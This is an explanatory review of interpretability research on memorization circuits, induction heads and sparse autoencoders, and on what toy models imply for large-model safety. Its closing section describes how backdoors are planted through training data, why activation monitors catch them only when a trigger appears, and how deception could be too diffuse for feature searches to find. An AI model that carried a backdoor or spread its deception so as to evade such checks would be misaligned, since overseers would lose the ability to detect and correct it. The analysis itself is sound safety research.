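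Some of this early progress can't be memorization of the sequences. If a sequence has at most five copies scattered at random through the training data, there is less than a 5% chance that the model has seen any of them in the first 1% of training. The model was probably better at predicting these sequences from the start because they resemble other text. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inspected rare sequences that a Pythia model seemed to have memorized. Just over half were templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt, and about a fifth were variants of other texts. The rest continued a pattern, such as a numbered list, or combined common phrases. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the sequence appeared in training could already produce it. Eichin and colleagues excluded code and text with repeated parts,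 but probably not every template or variant.

Eichin and colleagues also studied why some sequences need many copies. At each checkpoint, they compared the weight changes that would reduce the error on a sequence with those produced by other training text. For recited sequences the two tended to conflict, especially in the lowest layers, so training on other text kept undoing what the model had stored and further copies had to restore it. For recollected sequences there was little conflict. This partly supports the idea that rare sequences are stored separately, because training on other text seems not to disturb them. Weight decay also worked against recited sequences in the 1-billion-parameter model, as expected from the account of grokking, but in the largest models it slightly favoured memorization on average. The weight changes were simulated, because Pythia's developers did not publish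 everything needed to reconstruct them.

In one experiment, the researchers ranked the parameters outside the embeddings by how much each had contributed to learning the 64 memorized sequences, then set the top ones to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing two parameters in every 100,000 was enough to stop all exact recitation of these sequences, and the error on other text changed only modestly.

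This result is similar to the removable storage in the toy models, but here the researchers selected one set of parameters for all 64 sequences together, and many of those parameters were in the attention layers. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, removing a single attention head in the first layer had much the same effect. The model could then recite only 6 of the 64 sequences, and its error on other text rose by about 0.25. Reciting nearly all the memorized sequences depends on this head, so it is a shared component rather than the place where one of them is stored. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

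Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If an edit reduces a model's accuracy to 90% per token, the chance of getting 32 tokens in a row right is about 3%, even though most of the passage is still recoverable. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2-XL, choosing heads that the model did not need to predict Wikipedia text. The number of sequences it recited fell by 91%, while its predictions on Wikipedia improved slightly. Removing 558 heads chosen with a different benchmark reduced recitation by 80%. Since removing different sets of heads reduced recitation, no narrow group of heads seems to hold the memorized text. The researchers tested each edited model only on the benchmark they had used to choose the heads, so other skills may have suffered.

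### A circuit for starting to recite

The most detailed circuit for verbatim memorization comes from Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*. They collected about 4,000 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, could continue perfectly for 50 tokens. They shortened each prompt until the model departed from the memorized text. At that point, a single token determines whether the model recites the rest of the passage or writes something new.

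Lasy and colleagues exchanged activations between closely matched prompts and found 141 connections between components, 0.43% of the total, that largely controlled this choice. The same connections also mattered after recitation had begun. Replacing their activity with activity from a prompt that had diverged from the memorized text cut the model's accuracy on the next memorized token from 97% to 12%. This also worked on text from other sources, cutting accuracy from 78% to 9% on computer code and from 90% to 5% on web pages. A smaller circuit of 14 connections could control whether recitation continued, but could not reliably control whether it started.

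Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger starts recitation, while the text itself is stored widely across the model. This would explain why a few components can stop the recitation of many different passages. But the evidence for the trigger is limited. The circuits performed poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from matched prompts, and they were much better at preventing recitation than at inducing it.

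If there is such a trigger, blocking it would hide a passage without erasing it. Huang and colleagues tested this on three methods for making GPT-Neo forget memorized passages. With two of them, the share of passages the model could still recite in full rose from 22% to 56% when the researchers altered the prompts slightly, for example by starting at a different point or replacing a word with a similar one. The third method, which removed neurons, worked better against altered prompts but often made the model repeat itself. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* claims only to suppress a particular continuation of a particular prompt, not to remove the underlying information.

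### Rebuilding a passage from general skills

Huang and colleagues also provide the strongest causal evidence that memorization uses general mechanisms. They continued training two copies of a Pythia checkpoint on the same data, but one copy also saw a set of new passages many times. The other copy, the control, shows what the model could do without having seen those passages.

The control correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the first copy recited, so the first copy may not need to store these tokens at all. To study the rest, Huang and colleagues copied activations from the first copy into the control, which was possible because the two models were still very similar. Some of the copied activations made the control produce the next memorized token. In most layers, more than half of these still worked when the control used its own weights for that layer's computation, although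 it had never learned the passage. For a few components in the lower layers, only about 30% still worked, and the researchers think these components probably hold memorized information.

No transplant at a single location reliably made the control model produce even four memorized tokens in a row. Some recited tokens depended mainly on the words just before them, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one, and not on the prompt that started the recitation. The model therefore seems to rebuild a passage token by token, using stored information to fill in what its general skills can't predict, rather than retrieve the whole passage from one internal state. This fits another result from the same study, that models usually memorized more of an ordinary passage than of the same passage with its tokens shuffled. The transplants used a model with only 160 million parameters.

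How much harm it does to remove memorized text also depends on the text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 short children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the repeated material and switched them off. One method removed the random strings effectively with little damage to the model's other predictions, but it was less effective on the natural stories and did more damage.

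Random strings resemble the nearly unrelated lists in the toy models much more than ordinary stories do. A model can memorize an ordinary story more easily, by adjusting features it already has. Ghosal and colleagues proved for a simplified network that gradient descent does not converge to the fully separate solution in such cases.

Researchers have made language models store memorized text separately by changing how the models are trained. They assigned each repeated story its own set of neurons, which were active only during training on that story. Other text could not overwrite these neurons, so the memorized details tended to accumulate there. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off these neurons after training removed more than half of the models' advantage on the repeated stories. Their error on new text was about the same as after ordinary training. A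 transformer can therefore store passages at least partly separately, but ordinary training does little to encourage this.

### Wrong answers built on right ones

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied memorization that contradicts a general rule in *Reason to Rote*. They trained small transformers on four-digit addition and on two-hop questions about invented people, with wrong answers for about 5% of the training examples. Unlike the toy network that memorized random lists, these toy models also had a rule to learn.

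The addition model was trained on 40,000 problems, nearly all of them labelled correctly. It learned the rule for addition before it memorized the wrong answers, which is the reverse of grokking. By step 4,000 it gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled problems, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to give those wrong answers instead.

The model still partly computed the right answers after it had memorized the wrong ones. Du and colleagues used the logit lens to read the first digit of the answer from each layer. In the second-to-last layer, they found the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled problems and the memorized digit for about 10%. In the last layer, the memorized digit replaced the correct one almost every time.

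In principle, the two-hop model could repeat a memorized wrong answer about the crush of Adam's mentor without using the bridge entity, the mentor. To test this causally, the researchers removed the information about the mentor from the model's activations. The model's recall of the wrong answers got substantially worse, though its performance on new questions fell more. The model was therefore using the mentor, an intermediate result of correct reasoning, to retrieve the memorized wrong answers.

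In the addition model, Du and colleagues traced some of the memorization to small exceptions in the behaviour of individual neurons. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Memorization hardly changed this general pattern, but it reduced the neuron's activation for 3536 + 4028 from 2.07 to 0.18. The correct answer, 7564, is in the neuron's active range, and the reduced activation helped the model give the memorized answer, 6108, instead.

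Replacing the neurons' activations with those from before memorization mostly removed the wrong answers and left the model's accuracy on new sums at 100%. Memorization depended on the mechanism for addition, but not vice versa. Similarly, after Merullo and colleagues edited the image classifier, most of the mislabelled images went back to their true labels. Memorized material can therefore sometimes be removed even when it shares machinery with the model's other abilities. However, Du and colleagues had a copy of the model from before it memorized anything, and researchers rarely have a copy of a pretrained language model from before it memorized a particular passage.

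### Which picture fits language models better

For ordinary passages, the evidence favours the view that models memorize using the same mechanisms they use for language in general. The best support comes from the experiments by Huang and colleagues, because the control model shows directly what a model can do without having seen the passage. The difficulty of removing natural stories also supports this view. Separate storage is a better explanation for material that has little in common with anything else, such as random strings and random labels. Data-point features come from toy data with this property, so they are probably a better guide to how a model stores a password than a news article.

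Successful edits of language models provide only limited evidence that memorized passages are stored separately. Merullo and colleagues separated memorized text as a group from other text, and Eichin and colleagues removed parameters chosen for 64 sequences at once, so neither experiment isolated a single passage. Both measured success mainly by whether the model could still recite the text, but an edit could also prevent recitation by disrupting a shared trigger or slightly reducing the model's accuracy. A test that removes a single passage would therefore also need to check whether altered prompts can recover it.

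Arithmetic is hard to classify as either memorization or general computation. The curvature edit hurt it more than it hurt factual recall, and activations on simple sums resembled those on memorized text more than those on ordinary text. The model may have memorized many of the answers, or it may have a general method for adding that most text doesn't need. Feucht and colleagues found an example of such a method in Llama-3.1-8B, where the same 28 neurons handle months and hours as well as plain sums. The weights of such neurons would have low average curvature because few texts use them, even though they don't store any particular example.

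Merullo and colleagues leave both explanations open. Comparing the edit's effects on common and rare sums could distinguish them. If the model had memorized its answers, performance should fall most on rare sums, as it did on rare facts. If the edit instead damaged a general method, performance should fall about equally on both.

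## What changes with model size, training data and the method of explanation

A mechanism found in a toy model may not appear in a language model because the larger model has room for a different solution, because its training data does not favour the same one, or because the explanation was incomplete even for the toy model. Most comparisons change model size, training data and method of explanation at once. The modular-addition network and Llama-3.1-8B, for example, differ in size and training data, and researchers studied them with different methods. The most useful experiments vary one of these three factors and hold the other two fixed.

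### Induction heads from two layers upwards

The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, is the best-known mechanism that researchers found first in small models and then in large ones. They first found it in models with two layers of attention heads and no neurons. These models were tiny, but they weren't strictly toy models because they learned from ordinary text.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same heads in 34 transformers of different sizes. The circuit was hard to trace through the weights of the larger ones, so the researchers defined an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that is then repeated. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time and raise that token's score. Because the sequence is random, a head cannot pass this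 test by relying on common phrases.

They also measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, by subtracting the error on the 500th token from the error on the 50th. As induction heads formed, this difference grew abruptly in every model with more than one layer, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The final difference was about the same in models of very different sizes.

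The models' new mistakes also fit this account. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Induction heads appear at every size tested above one layer, but there is causal evidence that they produce most in-context learning only in small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this test on their largest models, where their argument rests mainly on induction heads forming at the same time as in-context learning improves, with only about 15 checkpoints per model. They acknowledge that models might be learning at this point to combine the work of several layers, which would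 produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

### The same circuits in larger Pythia models

The Pythia models are well suited to isolating the effect of size because they were all trained on the same data. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. For each task and checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activity on all other connections with activity from a misleading prompt.

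In the task studied in most detail, the model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, induction heads respond to the repeated name. A second group of heads uses this to steer attention away from John. Heads in the last group either copy "Mary" to the output or lower the score of "John".

Tigges and colleagues tested whether other models did the same by disabling the heads responsible for each step and comparing the damage with the damage from disabling everything that could feed into that step. Those heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% in the last step. These shares were similar in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

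The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over the copying.

Larger models used more components, and most of them had heads that detect duplicate tokens, which the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked. The heads that lower the scores of repeated names helped the Pythia models, but lowered the correct name's score in the model where researchers first described this circuit. So knowing what kind of head a model has is not enough to predict whether it helps or hurts.

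This is good evidence that size alone need not change the algorithm a model uses. However, Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do, which makes agreement more likely. They think harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may well show different trends. Their models also all belong to one family, with a shared architecture and training recipe.

### Five ways in which two mechanisms can match

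Trott proposes five criteria for saying that two models share a mechanism. The table applies them to induction heads.

| Criterion | What the models share | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Found at every size tested above one layer |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which the mechanism forms | About 2.5 to 5 billion tokens |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth | Similar relative depths |
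| Relational | How the component works with others | A pairing with a previous-token head, traced in small models |
| Configurational | A region of weight space or a geometric arrangement | Trott cites none |

Trott counts the relational match as true by definition because an induction circuit consists of two kinds of head. But Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour, so researchers still have to show that the two kinds are paired in large models. The periodic code for numbers is a configurational match, which does not by itself establish a functional one.

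Trott tested two of the criteria on heads that attend to the previous token, the kind that supplies information to an induction head. The models were Pythia versions with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. For each head h, Trott calculated the average attention from each token to the one before it:

R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ A(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the previous token, and the sum starts at the second token.

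Strong attention to the previous token consistently appeared after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation across all sizes and starting points. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more strongly. The location varied more than the timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the starting point.

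The agreement in timing is somewhat less impressive than it seems from the 95% figure, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise once at about the same step will look alike. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the models' predictions. The result is still a useful warning that a mechanism can be predictable in one respect and not in another.

### Skills that appear only in a large model

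Some mechanisms seem to require a large model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the language model Chinchilla picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The version with 70 billion parameters chose the right letter 68% of the time. The version with 7 billion chose it 26% of the time, about the same as guessing among four letters. When the researchers scored the smaller version on the text of the answers, it got 32%. It therefore had some of the knowledge but could not connect an answer to its letter. On artificial questions that required no knowledge, only the largest version did better than chance.

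A researcher who had studied only the smaller versions would have found no circuit for choosing letters. But Lieberum and colleagues think the skill probably appears only in larger models because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because it is hard to learn. If so, a much smaller network trained only on such questions might learn it easily. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that small networks needed to be much larger to learn modular addition when they also had to memorize unrelated material. The size a network needs to learn a mechanism therefore depends on what else it must learn from the data.

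Training data may also explain why models of different sizes learn skills at similar times. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills that are useful most often, so models trained on the same data learn them in the same order. A toy model trained on one task has no such order, so findings about its circuit could transfer to a language model even if findings about when the circuit forms do not.

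### Changing the data instead of the size

Changing the training data can have large effects even when a network's size stays roughly the same. It changed the geometry of features in the ReLU output model that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia words, and it determined whether the small transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained grokked.

Switching from one dataset of ordinary text to another seems to matter less, at least for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues trained some of their small models on a different dataset and saw the same abrupt change. This is to be expected, because induction heads continue repeated sequences and almost any kind of text contains recurring names and phrases.

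Both the small and the large models learned induction heads from text, so the transfer of these heads is evidence that small size is not an obstacle. It is only weak evidence about whether mechanisms learned from artificial data transfer. If those mechanisms fail to transfer, the data are a more likely reason than model size. A cleaner test would be to train the same architecture once on an artificial task and once on text in which that task occurs naturally, then compare the circuits.

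### Explanations that work only on familiar data

An explanation can also fail without any change in the model. Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which the activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice by running the simplified networks and comparing their predictions with those of the original networks.

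The researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one that is still open. An attention head in the second layer does this by comparing a vector for the current position, the query, with a vector for each earlier position, the key. They simplified only this head's queries and keys.

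A simplified version of the model that kept only four of the 32 dimensions matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On new patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original got about 75% of its predictions right. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified version failed in some of these cases where the original succeeded, such as at depths of 11 and 12.

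The simplified version seems to have kept whether the depth was odd or even but lost finer information about depth. Matching brackets always have the same parity, so parity is often enough on familiar strings. A researcher who looked only at the main directions would have found a real feature of the model but underestimated how well the model generalizes.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues replaced the head's attention, which is normally spread over several positions, with attention to only the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Simplifying a model can therefore hide the original's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

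The problem also occurred on real code. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character of Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in the unfamiliar languages than in Java, even among characters the original model had predicted correctly. Deeper nesting in Java functions made no clear difference, perhaps because nearby text often indicates which bracket comes next.

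The gap was largest for the more algorithmic predictions, such as closing a bracket or repeating an earlier name. Simplifying one attention head, which appears to be an induction head, to 16 of its 64 dimensions left 75% of the correct predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in another language. The mechanism still worked in the new languages, but the low-dimensional description matched it less closely.

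Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible sums, so researchers can check an explanation of a model that performs it against every input. They cannot check every possible string of brackets or code, let alone everything a language model might read.

### A partly correct explanation in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues had the same difficulty with a large language model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They first looked for the components that most directly raise the score of the correct letter. Just 32 of the model's more than 5,000 attention heads and 13 of its 80 layers of neurons accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. When they copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. Standard methods for locating important components worked on a model of this size.

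Working out what the components represent was harder. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer. Other heads move information about the correct answer's content to the end of the prompt, and the correct letter heads use it to select a letter. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys of these heads into three dimensions with no loss of performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's position in a list, such as "second item", whatever its label.

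To test this, they changed the prompts. The compressed version still worked when they changed the punctuation between the answers or removed the introductory sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, it recovered only a third to half of the loss, their measure of prediction error. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the model itself did poorly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

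The heads apparently use both a general feature for position in a list and something specific to the usual letters. With random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions but were weaker. "Second item in a list" is therefore a partly correct description, and testing only on ordinary questions would never have shown what it leaves out. Neither size nor training data can explain why the description worked less well for random letters, because the model and its training stayed the same.

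If researchers oversimplify a toy model's mechanism and then search for the simplified version in a language model, they may conclude that the mechanism did not transfer when only their description of it is wrong. Testing the description on unusual inputs to the toy model first would reduce this risk.

### Checking sparse autoencoders when the features are known

Sparse autoencoders are a method of explanation that grew directly out of the toy model of superposition. If a network's activations are sums of a few feature directions from a much larger set, it should be possible to work backwards and find the set. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as

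x ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Here b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is a direction in a large dictionary, and zⱼ is how active that direction is. One part of the network, the encoder, calculates the activities from x. The other, the decoder, holds the directions. In the standard version, training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ · Σⱼ |zⱼ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty for activity, so that most of the zⱼ are zero for any given input. Newer versions limit the number of active directions instead. The hope is that the directions found this way are the ones the network itself uses.

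Researchers can check this directly in artificial data because they choose the directions themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each example by adding together about 20 of them with varying strengths. Earlier tests had typically used about twice as many directions as dimensions, whereas autoencoders for language models often use at least 32 times as many. The researchers gave their autoencoders the correct number of directions and level of activity. They counted a true direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8.

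When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of directions active for every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

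Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. With so many directions in so few dimensions, even a wrong dictionary has many ways to combine 20 of them into a reasonable approximation. Korznikov and colleagues used features that were independent of one another, unlike those in text, but TopK also did best on a different artificial benchmark, where the features are correlated.

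Researchers cannot run this check on language models because the models' true features are unknown. Shi and colleagues describe a useful middle case, a transformer trained on records of chess games. Its full set of features is also unknown, but the board position is known exactly. The best autoencoders reconstructed the board from the model's activations with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for classifiers trained on the correct answers and 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized model.

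Even there, a good score could be misleading, and the researchers could discover this only because they knew the correct board. At an early layer, where the model held little information about the board, autoencoders still scored 0.52. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, whose positions are easy to guess.

### Nearly random directions with good scores

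For language models, researchers rely on indirect tests. They may check whether a verbal description of a direction predicts when it will be active, or whether a single direction can identify a concept such as the language of a text. They also test edits, such as changing the activations for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still says that its people speak French.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an autoencoder could do on such tests without learning proper directions. They trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and restricted one part at a time. In one version, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined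 which inputs activated each direction. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12, with about 160 directions active at a time.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Identifying a concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Identifying a concept from five directions | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
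| Editing one attribute | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Verbal descriptions of the autoencoder's directions scored almost as well on average when the directions stayed near their random start (0.88) as when they were fully trained (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

This conclusion is fair, but the headline comparison makes the restricted versions look better than any one of them is, because it uses the best restricted version for each test. The figure for identifying concepts comes from the version with random directions, and the figure for editing comes from the version whose directions stay near their random start. Each restricted version does clearly worse than the fully trained autoencoder on at least one test.

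"Nearly random" directions can also learn more than the name suggests. A direction whose cosine with its random start is 0.8 can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any given feature, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection with a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible cosine with a given feature to about 0.3. The score for identifying a concept from one direction then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the score for editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The encoder, which determines when each direction is active, was fully trained in these versions, so it may account for much of the success of the verbal descriptions.

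Some tests do distinguish trained directions from random ones. Shi and colleagues cite a study of the circuit that a small GPT-2 model uses to choose between "John" and "Mary". Researchers tried to switch the model's answer by changing only a few directions, and an autoencoder with random directions did markedly worse than trained autoencoders. This test is more demanding because the researchers knew in advance what effect the edit should have.

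The restricted versions of TopK also scored close to the fully trained one on Gemma. It is still unknown whether TopK's success on artificial data carries over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues take the Gemma result as a sign that it does not, but that goes too far, because tests on which nearly random directions score about as well as good ones cannot show that TopK's directions are bad.

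On artificial data with realistic frequencies, even TopK missed more than half of the features, mostly rare ones. A data-point feature like those in toy models, active for a single memorized passage, would be among the rarest features in a language model, so a sparse autoencoder's failure to find one is very weak evidence that the model has none.

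## From toy-model findings to conclusions about the safety of large models

Many researchers study toy models in the hope of making large models safer. Their work has encouraged people to infer that researchers could find hidden triggers in a model, detect a new capability before the model shows it, and verify that a model lacks a dangerous feature. All three inferences go beyond what experiments on language models support. People who relied on them might trust an unsafe model, reject a safe one, or spend years on the wrong research.

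### Finding hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can plant one by adding examples with the trigger to the training data, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the trigger. Hobbhahn studied memorization in toy models partly in the hope that understanding it better would help researchers detect backdoors. Spelled out, the inference runs as follows:

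1. A model learns a backdoor by memorizing the training examples that contain the trigger.
2. Memorized examples have a recognizable form inside the model, such as a separate direction for each.
3. Researchers can search for this form without knowing the trigger.
4. Therefore, researchers can find backdoors before anyone uses them.

The second premise is the weakest. There is little evidence of data-point features in language models, which seem to store ordinary passages largely with the same mechanisms they use for other text. Memorized examples can also be hard to recognize. Hobbhahn could read them directly off the weights of the simplest networks, but found no way to decode them in slightly more complicated ones.

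The first premise is doubtful too. A useful backdoor has to work with prompts that the attacker never wrote, so the model must learn a general rule about the trigger. In the toy model's terms, the trigger is then a rare feature rather than a memorized example. Even if memorized examples had a recognizable form, a search for that form would also find the software licences and poems that language models memorize harmlessly.

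There is better evidence that activations can reveal a backdoor while it is in use. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors that standard behavioural tests can miss. Researchers detected the hidden behaviour from the models' activations. This result doesn't depend on how a model stores its training examples. But activations depend on the input, so a monitor that reads them can detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears, and can't show in advance that a model has none.

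The main risk of wrongly applying toy-model findings to large models is false reassurance, because a search for data-point features could find nothing in a model that has a backdoor. False alarms are also a problem when triggers are rare. Suppose a detector worked as well as the one for memorized images in Stable Diffusion, which detected 96% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If ten inputs in a million contained a trigger, it would flag nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 harmless inputs.

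### Warning of new capabilities

Developers would like to know during training whether a model is about to become capable of something dangerous. Results on grokking suggest a way to find out:

1. The circuit for a capability forms before the capability shows in the model's behaviour.
2. Researchers can measure the circuit while it is still forming.
3. The measure rises early enough, and gives few enough false alarms, for developers to act on it.
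4. Therefore, internal measures can warn developers of new capabilities.

The first premise has some support outside toy models, for example from the grammatical attention heads in BERT. The second is the weakest, because researchers derive progress measures from a finished circuit, which doesn't exist for a capability that no model has yet.

Barez and colleagues find the same problem with the local learning coefficient, a measure of the effective complexity of a network's solution. Changes in the coefficient coincide with known stages of training, but no one has yet used it to predict a stage before it happened.

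Researchers could instead derive a measure from a smaller model that already has the capability. Tigges and colleagues found similar circuits across the Pythia models, which suggests that this might work for simple tasks. For harder tasks, the larger model might learn the same capability through a different mechanism. For example, a measure could track whether a model answers questions about months by rotating around a circle of twelve. It would probably have given no warning for Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to answer many such questions by ordinary addition.

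Internal measures also have to be judged against forecasts that don't use circuits. Barez and colleagues describe one based on fine-tuning, which makes a capability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Researchers measured how this effect depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. Using only small models, they could predict whether a capability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

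Some internal signals seem useful. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers found features associated with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. These features sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did. The researchers found them directly in language models, so this success doesn't depend on a circuit carrying over from a toy model.

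The harm from a missed warning or a false alarm depends on how developers respond to warnings. Barez and colleagues use the example of predicting whether a model will memorize a sensitive passage. A missed warning means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms. If the warning is about a dangerous capability, missing it could be far worse, but a false alarm could also stop a very expensive training run. Developers who had stopped several runs for nothing might start to ignore the warnings.

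### Verifying that a feature is absent

The third inference is the most ambitious. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and "to characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have". Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) presents the company's research on superposition as a foundation for larger goals of this kind. One version, sometimes called enumerative safety, is to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous:

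1. Any dangerous capability or intention has its own feature, or a few of them.
2. Researchers can recover all of the model's features.
3. Researchers can recognize a dangerous feature when they find one.
4. Therefore, if no recovered feature is dangerous, the model has no dangerous capability or intention.

The second premise has the clearest evidence against it. Even on artificial data with realistic feature frequencies, the best sparse autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed more than half of the features, mostly rare ones. A feature for a behaviour that a model almost never shows would presumably also be rare. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, reports that larger autoencoders trained on language models find concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error. So an autoencoder of any given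 size may still be missing features.

The first premise may also be false. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that deception could be so diffuse that no part of the model is deceptive. Barez and colleagues similarly describe a hypothetical safety team that checks the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contribute to deception and concludes that the model is safer. But the team never checked the features with harmless descriptions, which could still contribute to deception.

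A lower standard may be enough for other purposes. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda suggested that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, would be useful in combination with other methods. If these chances are independent, a monitor would detect a given concept at a given moment 81% of the time. That would be very good for monitoring but useless for proving that a concept is absent, because if the monitor always missed the same tenth of concepts, running it for longer would never reveal them.

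Showing that a feature is absent is much harder than showing that it is present. One convincing intervention can establish that a model has a direction for refusal, but evidence of absence depends on how much of the model the search covered. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report which parts of a model they examined, and claim only that they found no deception circuit in those parts. Without that qualification, the finding can falsely reassure a developer who is deciding whether to release the model.

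### The case for toy models

Testing a method on a toy model with known features can reveal a flaw before anyone relies on that method for safety. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, could count the features that their autoencoders missed only because they had chosen those features themselves.

Toy models also make it easy to correct mistaken explanations. Barez and colleagues recount a series of studies of networks that learned operations on mathematical groups, which include modular addition. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of how these networks work. The next year, Stander and colleagues argued that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that covered them.

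This history is encouraging for research on toy models, because other researchers could test the original explanation and improve on it within two years. But experts twice gave incomplete accounts of small networks trained on a known task, so explanations of large language models, which nobody can check as thoroughly, deserve less confidence.

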